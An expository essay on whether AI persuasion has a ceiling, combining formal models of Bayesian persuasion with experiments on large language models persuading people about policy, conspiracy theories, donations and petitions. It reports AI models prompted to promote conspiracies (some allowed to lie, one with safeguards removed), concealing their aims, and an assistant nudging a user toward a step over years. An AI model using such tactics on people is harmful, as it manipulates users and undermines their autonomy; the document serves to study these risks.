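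In one respect these matches were easier for the engine than persuasion would be. A listener can resist persuasion just by leaving the conversation with the same beliefs, which is in effect a draw. The Leela Chess Zero team reports that players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine would usually let them repeat moves while it was far behind. An engine that counted draws as losses would avoid repeating moves, but it would have to take more risks.

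### A game that lasts for years

Nearly all of these differences shrink if the persuader talks to the same person every day. Someone who consults an AI assistant daily for three years has more than a thousand conversations with it. Suppose each day there is a 0.1% chance that the person takes a decisive step the assistant has been encouraging. The chance that they take it within three years is about 67%. If a more persuasive assistant raised the daily chance to 0.2%, the three-year chance would be about 89%. An experiment with one conversation per participant would need tens of thousands of participants to detect the difference between the two assistants.

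The assistant also gets better feedback, because it can find out later whether the person followed its advice and learn which kinds of argument this person accepts. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests a similar improvement for chess. Leela's training used a model of human players in general, but an engine could learn from one opponent's past games which mistakes that person tends to make.

The calculation assumes, however, that one step is enough. A person can return to an old opinion after a weekend with friends, whereas a chess player who loses a queen rarely gets it back. Suppose the assistant needs to lead someone through ten small steps, and each week the person moves one step forward or one step back (or stays put if there is nothing to undo). If the chance of a step forward is 40%, the ten steps take about 800 weeks on average, or more than 15 years. At 50% they take about two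 years, and at 60% only 40 weeks.

A modest gain in skill could therefore make an enormous difference when the assistant and the rest of the person's life have about equal influence. If friends, family and second opinions have much more influence, the same gain makes little practical difference, because the process would still take longer than a lifetime. Unlike a chess player, who loses the game by walking out, the person can also stop using the assistant at any point and lose only its help.

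## How far prior beliefs limit a persuader

A persuader has to start from what the listener already believes, whereas a chess engine can win whatever its opponent believes. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that her gearbox is failing, and a mechanic then tells her that it is. If he is honest and fairly good at his job, he might say this about nine in ten failing gearboxes and, by mistake, about one in ten sound ones. Among 1,000 cars like hers, 100 would have failing gearboxes, and he would correctly diagnose 90 of them. He would also misdiagnose 90 of the 900 sound ones. She should now think the chance is 90 in 180, or 50%.

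In Bayesian updating, a listener multiplies her prior odds that a claim is true by how much more often she would meet the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a driver puts the odds that her gearbox is failing at 1 to 9, and a mechanic tells her that it is. If he is nine times as likely to say this when a gearbox is failing as when it isn't, her odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If he told every customer the same thing, she should stay at 10%, however well he put it. How much she changes her mind therefore depends on what she knows about the speaker as well as on what he says.

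### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a persuader can gain from a listener who updates her beliefs perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results.

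The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts them all. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions.

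He can't reach 61%. Over the 100 cases the judge's beliefs have to average 30%, because she started at 30% and allows for the way the prosecutor gathers evidence. Sixty cases at 50% and forty at zero use up the whole average. In general, if a listener has a prior *p* and acts only when her belief reaches *t*, the share of cases in which she acts, multiplied by *t*, can't exceed *p*. Therefore

highest chance of success = min(1, *p*/*t*).

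For a claim she thinks 1% likely and a request she would grant only at 90% confidence, the limit is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%.

A cleverer persuader can't beat this limit, because any message that raises the listener's belief when she hears it must lower her belief when she doesn't. If a defendant's fingerprints would be damning, a report without fingerprints counts in his favour. Longer contact doesn't help either. Her belief after each further conversation must still average out to the prior, so the chance that it ever reaches *t* is at most *p*/*t*, however many conversations they have. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the persuader can't do better with any other form of communication with the same listener than he can in their set-up. The limit therefore covers persuaders who lie or conceal things, as long as the listener expects it.

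The limit is an average over cases in which the claim is true and cases in which it is false, so a persuader can exceed it when the claim is true. If the 1% claim is true and the persuader can prove it, belief can rise to 100%. The limit is stricter for false claims, since the claim can be false in at most a fraction 1 − *t* of the cases that convince the listener. The highest chance of convincing her of something false is *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)), or 1 if that is smaller.

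| Prior | Belief needed to act | Highest chance of success overall | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Prior beliefs do little to limit a persuader who makes small requests. If a precaution costs £10 and would save £1,000 if a warning is true, it makes sense to take it even if you think the warning has only a 1% chance of being true. Prior beliefs limit a persuader most when people must do drastic things for reasons they find very unlikely, as mind control would require.

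The result assumes that the listener knows the persuader's strategy, that she updates correctly and that her goals stay fixed. Changing only her goals can be enough to remove the limit. Suppose the prosecutor befriends the judge and gradually convinces her that freeing a guilty person is three times as bad as jailing an innocent one. She will then convict anyone she thinks is more than 25% likely to be guilty. Since she starts out thinking each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, she convicts everyone without seeing any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this by assuming that the prosecutor can't pay the judge or change what she gains from each verdict.

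### Offering a new explanation of known facts

Lawyers on opposite sides often agree on the facts and argue about what they mean. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who only offers an interpretation of facts that both he and the listener already know. The listener has a default account of those facts, and she switches to the persuader's account if, given her prior, it makes the facts at least as probable as her default does. She doesn't consider why the persuader chose that account.

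In one example, a broker wants an investor named Pat to buy into a fund. Pat thinks 20% of such funds are good and will invest only if he thinks this one has at least a 50% chance of being good. The fund had high returns last year. Pat assumes by default that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, so he expected a 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% chance of high returns. Seeing them raises his belief that the fund is good to (0.2 × 0.75)/0.35, or about 43%, which isn't enough for him to invest.

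If the broker claimed that only good funds ever have high returns, Pat would not believe it, because high returns would then have had a probability of just 20%, compared with 35% under his own account. The broker does best by saying that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This also gives high returns a probability of 35%, and it raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%, so he invests.

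The general limit follows from Bayes's rule. Let *P* be the prior for some state of the world, *L* the probability of the facts if that state holds, and *F* the overall probability of the facts under the account the listener adopts. Her new belief is *P* × *L*/*F*. Since *L* is at most 1, this can't exceed *P*/*F*. The listener adopts only an account that fits at least as well as her default, whose fit we can call *D*, so

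highest belief = min(1, *P*/*D*).

For Pat, this is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. If he thought only 10% of funds were good, high returns would have a probability of 30% under his default account, and no interpretation could raise his belief above 33%.

The limit disappears when the facts are surprising enough. In a version of the example where returns can also be very high, such returns have a probability of only 7% under Pat's default account. Since 20% divided by 7% is more than 1, the broker can convince him that the fund is certainly good. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also describe an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success puts the next company's chance at 57%. A persuader can raise this to 80% by saying that something changed after the failures, so that only the last three companies count. The record is about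 five times as probable under the second story (8.3% against 1.7%), so the investor accepts it even if the first story is true. An investor willing to consider any story could be persuaded that the chance is 99%.

A more intelligent persuader would find the best-fitting story sooner, but once someone has found it, *P*/*D* doesn't depend on intelligence. The persuader can still raise the limit by choosing which facts to discuss. Suppose a listener gives a conspiracy a 1% chance, and the persuader brings up five unrelated oddities, each of which her default account makes 50% likely. That account's fit to all five is about 3%, so the limit on her belief rises from 1% to 32%. Two more such oddities remove the limit. Books about conspiracies often do this by piling up details that the official account wasn't meant to explain. In the model, more ambiguous evidence gives the persuader more room,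 but enough evidence with only one reasonable interpretation defeats any false story.

Speaking before the facts are in can help the persuader further, because he can offer several interpretations and let the listener pick whichever fits. A politician might say that if he wins, the people have spoken, and if he loses, someone rigged the count. Suppose a voter gives a 40% chance that he is the people's real choice and thinks he is equally likely to win or lose. If she kept to one account, her belief would have to average 40% over the two results, but by switching accounts she can end up at 80% whichever happens. The limit is twice the prior with two equally likely results, and five times the prior with five.

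Competition between persuaders restores some of the limit set by prior beliefs. If a story makes the known facts unlikely, a rival can offer one that fits them better, so competition favours stories in which the facts were bound to happen whatever the truth. Such facts give a listener no reason to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why beliefs in public life seem so hard to change, although a single persuader can move people a long way. The listener in their model never invents a story of her own, which makes persuasion easier than it would often be in practice.

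### Finding the facts that convince

A persuader with many true facts must also decide which to mention. Ten facts allow 1,024 selections, thirty allow over a billion, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The persuader can't rate the facts one by one, because each can change the meaning of the others. Leaving three companies in two years hurts a job applicant's chances, unless the employer also learns that all three went bankrupt.

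Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues that deciding whether any selection of facts would push a listener's belief past a given threshold is NP-complete. As with a very large sudoku, anyone can quickly check a finished solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Wojtowicz suggests that people adopt other people's arguments, even when all the facts are public, partly because checking that an argument works is much easier than finding it.

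In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) points out that the original proof mistakenly sets the threshold at complete certainty, where the problem is easy. The persuader can disclose everything, because if all the facts together don't prove the claim, no selection of them will. Grastien gives a new proof that the general problem, with thresholds below certainty, is NP-hard.

The result is weak evidence for a ceiling. If a persuader had to try every selection of facts, doubling its computing power would let it handle only one more fact, but ordinary cases may be easier than the worst case. Wojtowicz gives the example of someone who wants an average to look high and only has to report the high numbers. A persuader also seldom needs the best selection when a fairly good one will do. Where the problem is hard, a more intelligent persuader might find combinations of facts that people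 miss, at least until the search becomes too large for it as well.

The listener in this model takes the disclosed facts at face value and doesn't consider what the persuader left out. A more suspicious listener would treat the persuader's choice of which facts to disclose as evidence.

### Discounting a speaker who could argue for anything

Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true and then hear an argument for it that you can't fault. If the speaker could come up with such an argument for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, your belief should rise to 40%. If a much better speaker could do so for every true claim and 95% of false ones, your belief should rise only to about 10.5%. So beyond some point, the more skilled a speaker is, the less their arguments should convince a listener who knows how skilled they are. Scott Alexander reached much the same policy from experience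 and calls it "epistemic learned helplessness."

Someone who ignores every clever argument will also ignore the correct ones. A persuader that has evidence the listener can check, such as a document or a working machine, can use it to get around this policy. A persuader can also hide how capable it is, or that it is trying to persuade at all.

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when a chatbot can't hide its aim. In one, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy using facts, without revealing its aim. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy, and those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated moved 13.1. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal,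 and moved only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, including the group without a label. Those who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. The researchers found no sign that the disclosure worked better or worse for people who already supported the policy. Everyone had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have left immediately after learning the chatbot's purpose.

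*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a more general warning in two experiments. Before talking with an AI about politics, some of the 3,208 American participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident, follow instructions to persuade, and present only one side. Across both experiments, people who read this changed their views 48% less than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the AI would push them, and this added no detectable protection.

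The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. The AI argued against nearly everyone's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. So some of the change in both groups was probably not persuasion. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the change that did come from persuasion. The study hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

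Both studies suggest that people partly discount a persuader once they understand its purpose. The remaining effect may mean that they discounted too little, or that the AI had good evidence, which a sensible person should accept even from a biased source. Participants weren't told which claims were accurate, so neither study can separate these explanations. The second explanation would fit the earlier finding that a warning made no detectable difference when an AI argued against conspiracy theories, where the facts mostly supported its case.

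### Whether firm beliefs resist

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory of the participant's own choosing by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Strong prior beliefs didn't make these people impossible to persuade, despite conspiracy believers' reputation for ignoring evidence. But a 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a typical believer became less sure without giving the theory up.

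Those theories were mostly old, and the AI could draw on decades of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method within 11 days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants already suspected a conspiracy. Debating the theory with the AI lowered their belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment (472 people) and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment (1,042 people), compared with chatting with it about something else. Most of this effect remained when the comparison was with people who read a list of the known facts.

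Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so no ordinary account explained the event well. By Schwartzstein and Sunderam's reasoning, a false story persuades most easily in these conditions, and within a week half of Americans had heard that someone staged the attack. The AI couldn't offer a much better account. It used fewer facts and arguments than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often advised caution while so much was unknown. Belief in the conspiracy fell, but trust in the official explanation didn't detectably rise.

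The strongest believers didn't resist more than the others. In the Trump experiment, the effect wasn't clearly related to how firmly people had believed at the start. In the Kirk experiment, it was about 3 points larger for someone who had started 20 points higher. Part of the reason may be that someone who starts at 90 can drop further than someone who starts at 30. The conversations were also private and about a distant event, and participants could change their minds without losing friends or standing, a risk that can keep people from giving up a religious belief.

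Debating the AI had mixed effects on later beliefs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman was found near him, and people who had earlier debated the AI had about half the odds of saying the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church and detected no effect on suspicions about it.

An AI can also push people towards a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In one version the AI could use only accurate claims, and in the others it was allowed to lie. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

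| AI persuader | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A seventh AI persuader, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The researchers' automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the truth can explain much of the fall in the right-hand column but not the rises in the middle one. A perfect Bayesian who knew that the AI had orders to promote the theory could not expect to leave the conversation more convinced. These participants did not know about the orders. Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that listeners know what a persuader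 wants is therefore the first to fail, and without it *p*/*t* does not protect listeners.

The version limited to accurate claims still raised belief a little by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving out the context, much as in Wojtowicz's model. Checking each statement wouldn't have exposed this tactic.

In other results, the truth had an advantage. With the first version in the table, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers then told the second group that the AI had misled them, and used another AI to correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. This shows that the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least within minutes of forming. Nobody knows whether a correction would work as well a month later.

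People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. Even the largest rise could be due to chance. A persuader who needs people to act openly on a new belief may therefore achieve less than the change in private belief suggests.

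All of these people started out unsure, at about 55 on average, where evidence moves a belief furthest. If we treat their answers as probabilities, a conversation that raised them from 55 to 68.6 multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The same multiplier would take someone who gives the theory a 1% chance to 1.8%. That person would need eight such conversations, each with fresh evidence of the same strength, to pass 50%. Costello and colleagues leave testing their method on people who firmly reject a theory to later experiments.

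## What experiments show as AI persuaders improve

If a ceiling on persuasion is close, better AI systems should soon stop being more persuasive than earlier ones. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by comparing weaker and stronger systems on similar groups of people. Many of the main experiments come from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so a weakness in their methods could affect several results at once. Nearly all the participants were paid online survey-takers.

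### Larger models and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, used 24 language models to write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy questions. They then randomly assigned 25,982 adults to read a message from a model, one from a human researcher or no message before giving their opinion. The largest models had at least a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest.

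A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 points, so going from 5 billion to 10 billion parameters helped as much as going from 150 billion to 300 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest commercial models in the test, were not detectably more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was detectably more persuasive than the human researchers.

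The team then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive. Emotional language, moral language, length and readability did not reliably predict how much a message changed people's views. A score out of three did, based only on whether the text was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often lost points, while the best models already scored three. After adjusting for this score, the researchers could no longer detect any benefit from model size, and they inferred that the persuasiveness of single messages faced "an imminent ceiling".

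A ceiling of this kind is plausible for a single message, because there may be little left to improve once a 200-word text is clear and on topic, and the text can't respond to a reader's objections. The researchers put the ceiling at roughly 12 points, but they had not trained the models to persuade and warned that trained models might go higher.

### What conversation, training and instructions add

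The same models are considerably more persuasive when the reader can reply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political questions. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

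The researchers also measured what various improvements to the AI were worth.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several drafts, for open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 points |
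| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual listener | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the newer one's advantage presumably came from post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. A developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain 3.5 points from scale alone, according to the estimate in the table. Among commercial models, scale had no reliable effect. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both were probably much larger.

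Picking among drafts is a small, working version of the search for the best message. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to give the predictor much choice. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations brought no detectable gain.

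These results weaken the objection that developers have nothing to train a persuader on, at least for small changes of opinion. They also count against the idea that persuasion depends mainly on knowing the listener, since personal information never added a full point. But the AI knew only a person's starting opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, while an assistant in daily use could learn far more.

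More persuasion tended to come with less accuracy. Across all the conversations, 81% of the AI's checkable claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, so lying did not itself seem to help. The errors may simply result from an AI trying to produce as many facts as it can.

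Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points for an AI that combined the best model, instructions and training, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tried. The estimate was 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in these highly persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

### From parity with humans to a lead

Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.07.

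The results behind this average varied widely. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers accounted for several differences between the studies at once, conversation did better than single messages, but they warned that 12 comparisons are too few to trust such an analysis. The tie therefore summarizes older systems reasonably well but is a poor guide to newer ones.

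Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared more recent models with campaign advertisements. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. A similar comparison with an older model had found no clear difference. However, the conversations also took more time. The advertisement lasted at most a minute, whereas the typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the AI.

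The researchers tested models in August 2025 and again that November, but the results aren't directly comparable because the AI always argued against the participant's own view in the second round. Grok 4 took part in both rounds, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1 point behind Grok 4, while its successor GPT-5 was nearly 4 points ahead. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 3 points to 6. On both policy questions, the newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models all did better against Grok 4 than their predecessors had. The margins of error are about as large as the gains, so this is only weak evidence that newer models persuade better.

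Instructions to use facts raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 points to 20 but lowered that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed much more in conversations where the AI urged people to act, for instance by calling a politician. But an AI may well start suggesting action once someone already agrees, and Chen and colleagues caution against treating the association as cause and effect.

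### Contests with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between AI and expert human persuaders from October 2025 to May 2026, and tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They selected 87 of the persuaders through a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the ten policy questions to argue. Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

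| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour and about £8 per conversation | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and a week's notice of the questions | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
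| 43 of the debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation and 8 more paid hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Everyone except the ordinary people also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved listeners by about 13 points on average. Their advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten questions.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each one had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained more facts, but they moved listeners only about 1 point more, which could be chance. Within the debaters' own studies, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

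No individual did better than the average AI. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two studies was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. This counts against the argument that persuasive power varies greatly between people and so has plenty of room to grow. But although the variation was small in these short text conversations between strangers about policy, AI still went well beyond the human range. The contests can't show how much a cult leader differs from an ordinary person after months of face-to-face contact.

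### An AI limited to human length and speed

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write about 55 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before each one. The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI beat the limited one by 4.2 points.

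Most of the AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much content it delivers in a given time. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. Listeners also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

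The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone made the difference. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. GPT-5 also did worse when instructed to use facts, which is another reason to doubt that more claims always help.

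Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Which explanation is right affects the ceiling on persuasion. If a list works because it contains the right argument, a more intelligent AI could pick out that argument and get the same effect in 50 words. If it works because its length makes the case look strong, intelligence would add little, and the benefit of more claims would probably stop once the case looked strong enough.

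Adding more text soon becomes impractical. As a rough illustration, suppose each further tripling of the number of claims adds about 4 points, as going from 12 to 37 did. Six replies of 294 words take a little over 7 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Tripling the text would raise the reading time to about 22 minutes and add 4 points. Tripling it again would raise the reading time to more than an hour and add another 4.

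An AI could put off the problem by writing more concisely. The limited AI used about 28 words per claim, compared with 48 for the unrestricted one. At 28 words per claim, 111 claims would take about 13 minutes to read. The four points per tripling are also only a guess, because nobody has tested conversations with so many claims. People might get bored or stop taking anything in well before the end. If the channel and the time are fixed, reading speed limits how much an AI can convey, however intelligent it is, though a more intelligent AI might need to convey less.

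### Donations and petitions

The AI's lead was even larger when the researchers measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

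This choice involved real money, and the AI outperformed professional canvassers. But part of a £1 bonus is very little to give up. The canvassers were also limited to text, and the researchers acknowledge that humans may be more persuasive when people can see and hear them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which an AI tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The AI had a weaker effect on a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money. It raised the average by 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

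The kind of persuasion that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies increased signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2. Across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and signing were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), though with so few versions the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

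The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. Much of its success therefore came from getting people to act on views they already held, whereas mind control would require making people act against their views. A curve for attitude change may also be a poor predictor of what AI can get people to do.

### What remains after months

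Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Only 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, about a seventh of the original. The AI was still ahead of the human persuaders, but by only 1.5 points.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. They detected no effect on donations about four and a half months later, when people who received another £1 gave roughly the same amount whomever they had talked to. Changes in belief can be more durable on other subjects, and those produced by conversations about conspiracy theories lasted at least two months.

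Since 1.9 points of the effect lasted, it is unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. If a lasting effect is always about a seventh of the immediate one, the 4 points that the AI gained from writing more and faster would shrink to little more than half a point after ten months.

### What the curve implies

In the 2025 experiments, the estimate for scale had the form

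effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(*C*),

where *C* is the amount of computation in training and *a* is a constant. Multiplying *C* by ten always adds 1.59 points. To double an effect of 12 points in this way, a developer would need about 35 million times as much computation, which is far beyond anyone's budget.

However, a logarithmic curve like this one never levels off, and computation is not the same as intelligence. Chess ratings also rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, and engines kept improving for decades. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of computation, the same data would fit persuasion rising steadily with intelligence. The curve is good evidence that adding computation alone is an inefficient way to increase persuasion, but weak evidence about whether greater intelligence has stopped helping.

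A curve that eventually flattens can also look logarithmic for a long stretch. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues tried more flexible curves and found that none fitted clearly better, but they could only compare AI models that existed at the time.

The answer scale limits how much persuasion can be measured, because nobody can score more than 100. If listeners start at 55 on average, no persuader can raise the average by more than 45 points. The measured effects are mostly between 5 and 16 points, so this limit can't be the main reason larger models gain so little. It has more influence on comparisons between people, since those who already agree have less room to move. This may partly explain why opponents show much larger effects.

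Some evidence suggests that persuasion is close to saturation. Single messages stopped becoming more persuasive once they were competent, and scale made no reliable difference among commercial models. The contest at human length, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of intelligence with the channel and time held fixed, ended in a tie. The AI systems in the 2026 contests also moved people by about 13 points, less than the 15.9 the researchers had estimated for the best combination a year earlier. That comparison is loose because the questions and participants were different, but it shows no sign of rapid improvement.

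Someone who expects AI's lead over humans to keep growing could reply that the 2024 ceiling applied to one format, and that allowing a conversation raised the effect by about half. Changes to a single model added 3.5 points in seven months. In studies published up to May 2025, AI and humans were equally persuasive on average, and a year later AI was beating champion debaters. Training for persuasion has also barely begun. The predictor that chose among drafts learned from 56,283 conversations, while AlphaZero played about 800 times as many games against itself.

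The results are consistent with AI's lead over humans still growing in ordinary conversation, where the AI can write at any length. They give much less support to the idea that AI has found better arguments than the best humans use. A good test would be to repeat the contest with each new generation of models, limiting the AI to the length a human would write, because a clear AI win would then be hard to attribute to how much it writes.

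Even then, the maximum persuasive effect would be unknown. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers try to persuade volunteers to leave their marriages or give up their life savings, so experiments stick to policy questions, petitions and small bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive systems. Their last contests took place in May 2026, and developers have released more capable models since.

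## Whether persuasion survives when people can ignore it

Nearly everyone in the experiments with AI persuaders had agreed in advance to have a conversation, usually for money. A voter who gets a text message from a campaign hasn't agreed to read it and can delete it unread. Limited attention therefore restricts persuasion separately from resistance. A better argument might still move someone who heard the first one and kept their opinion, but it has no effect on someone who never sees it.

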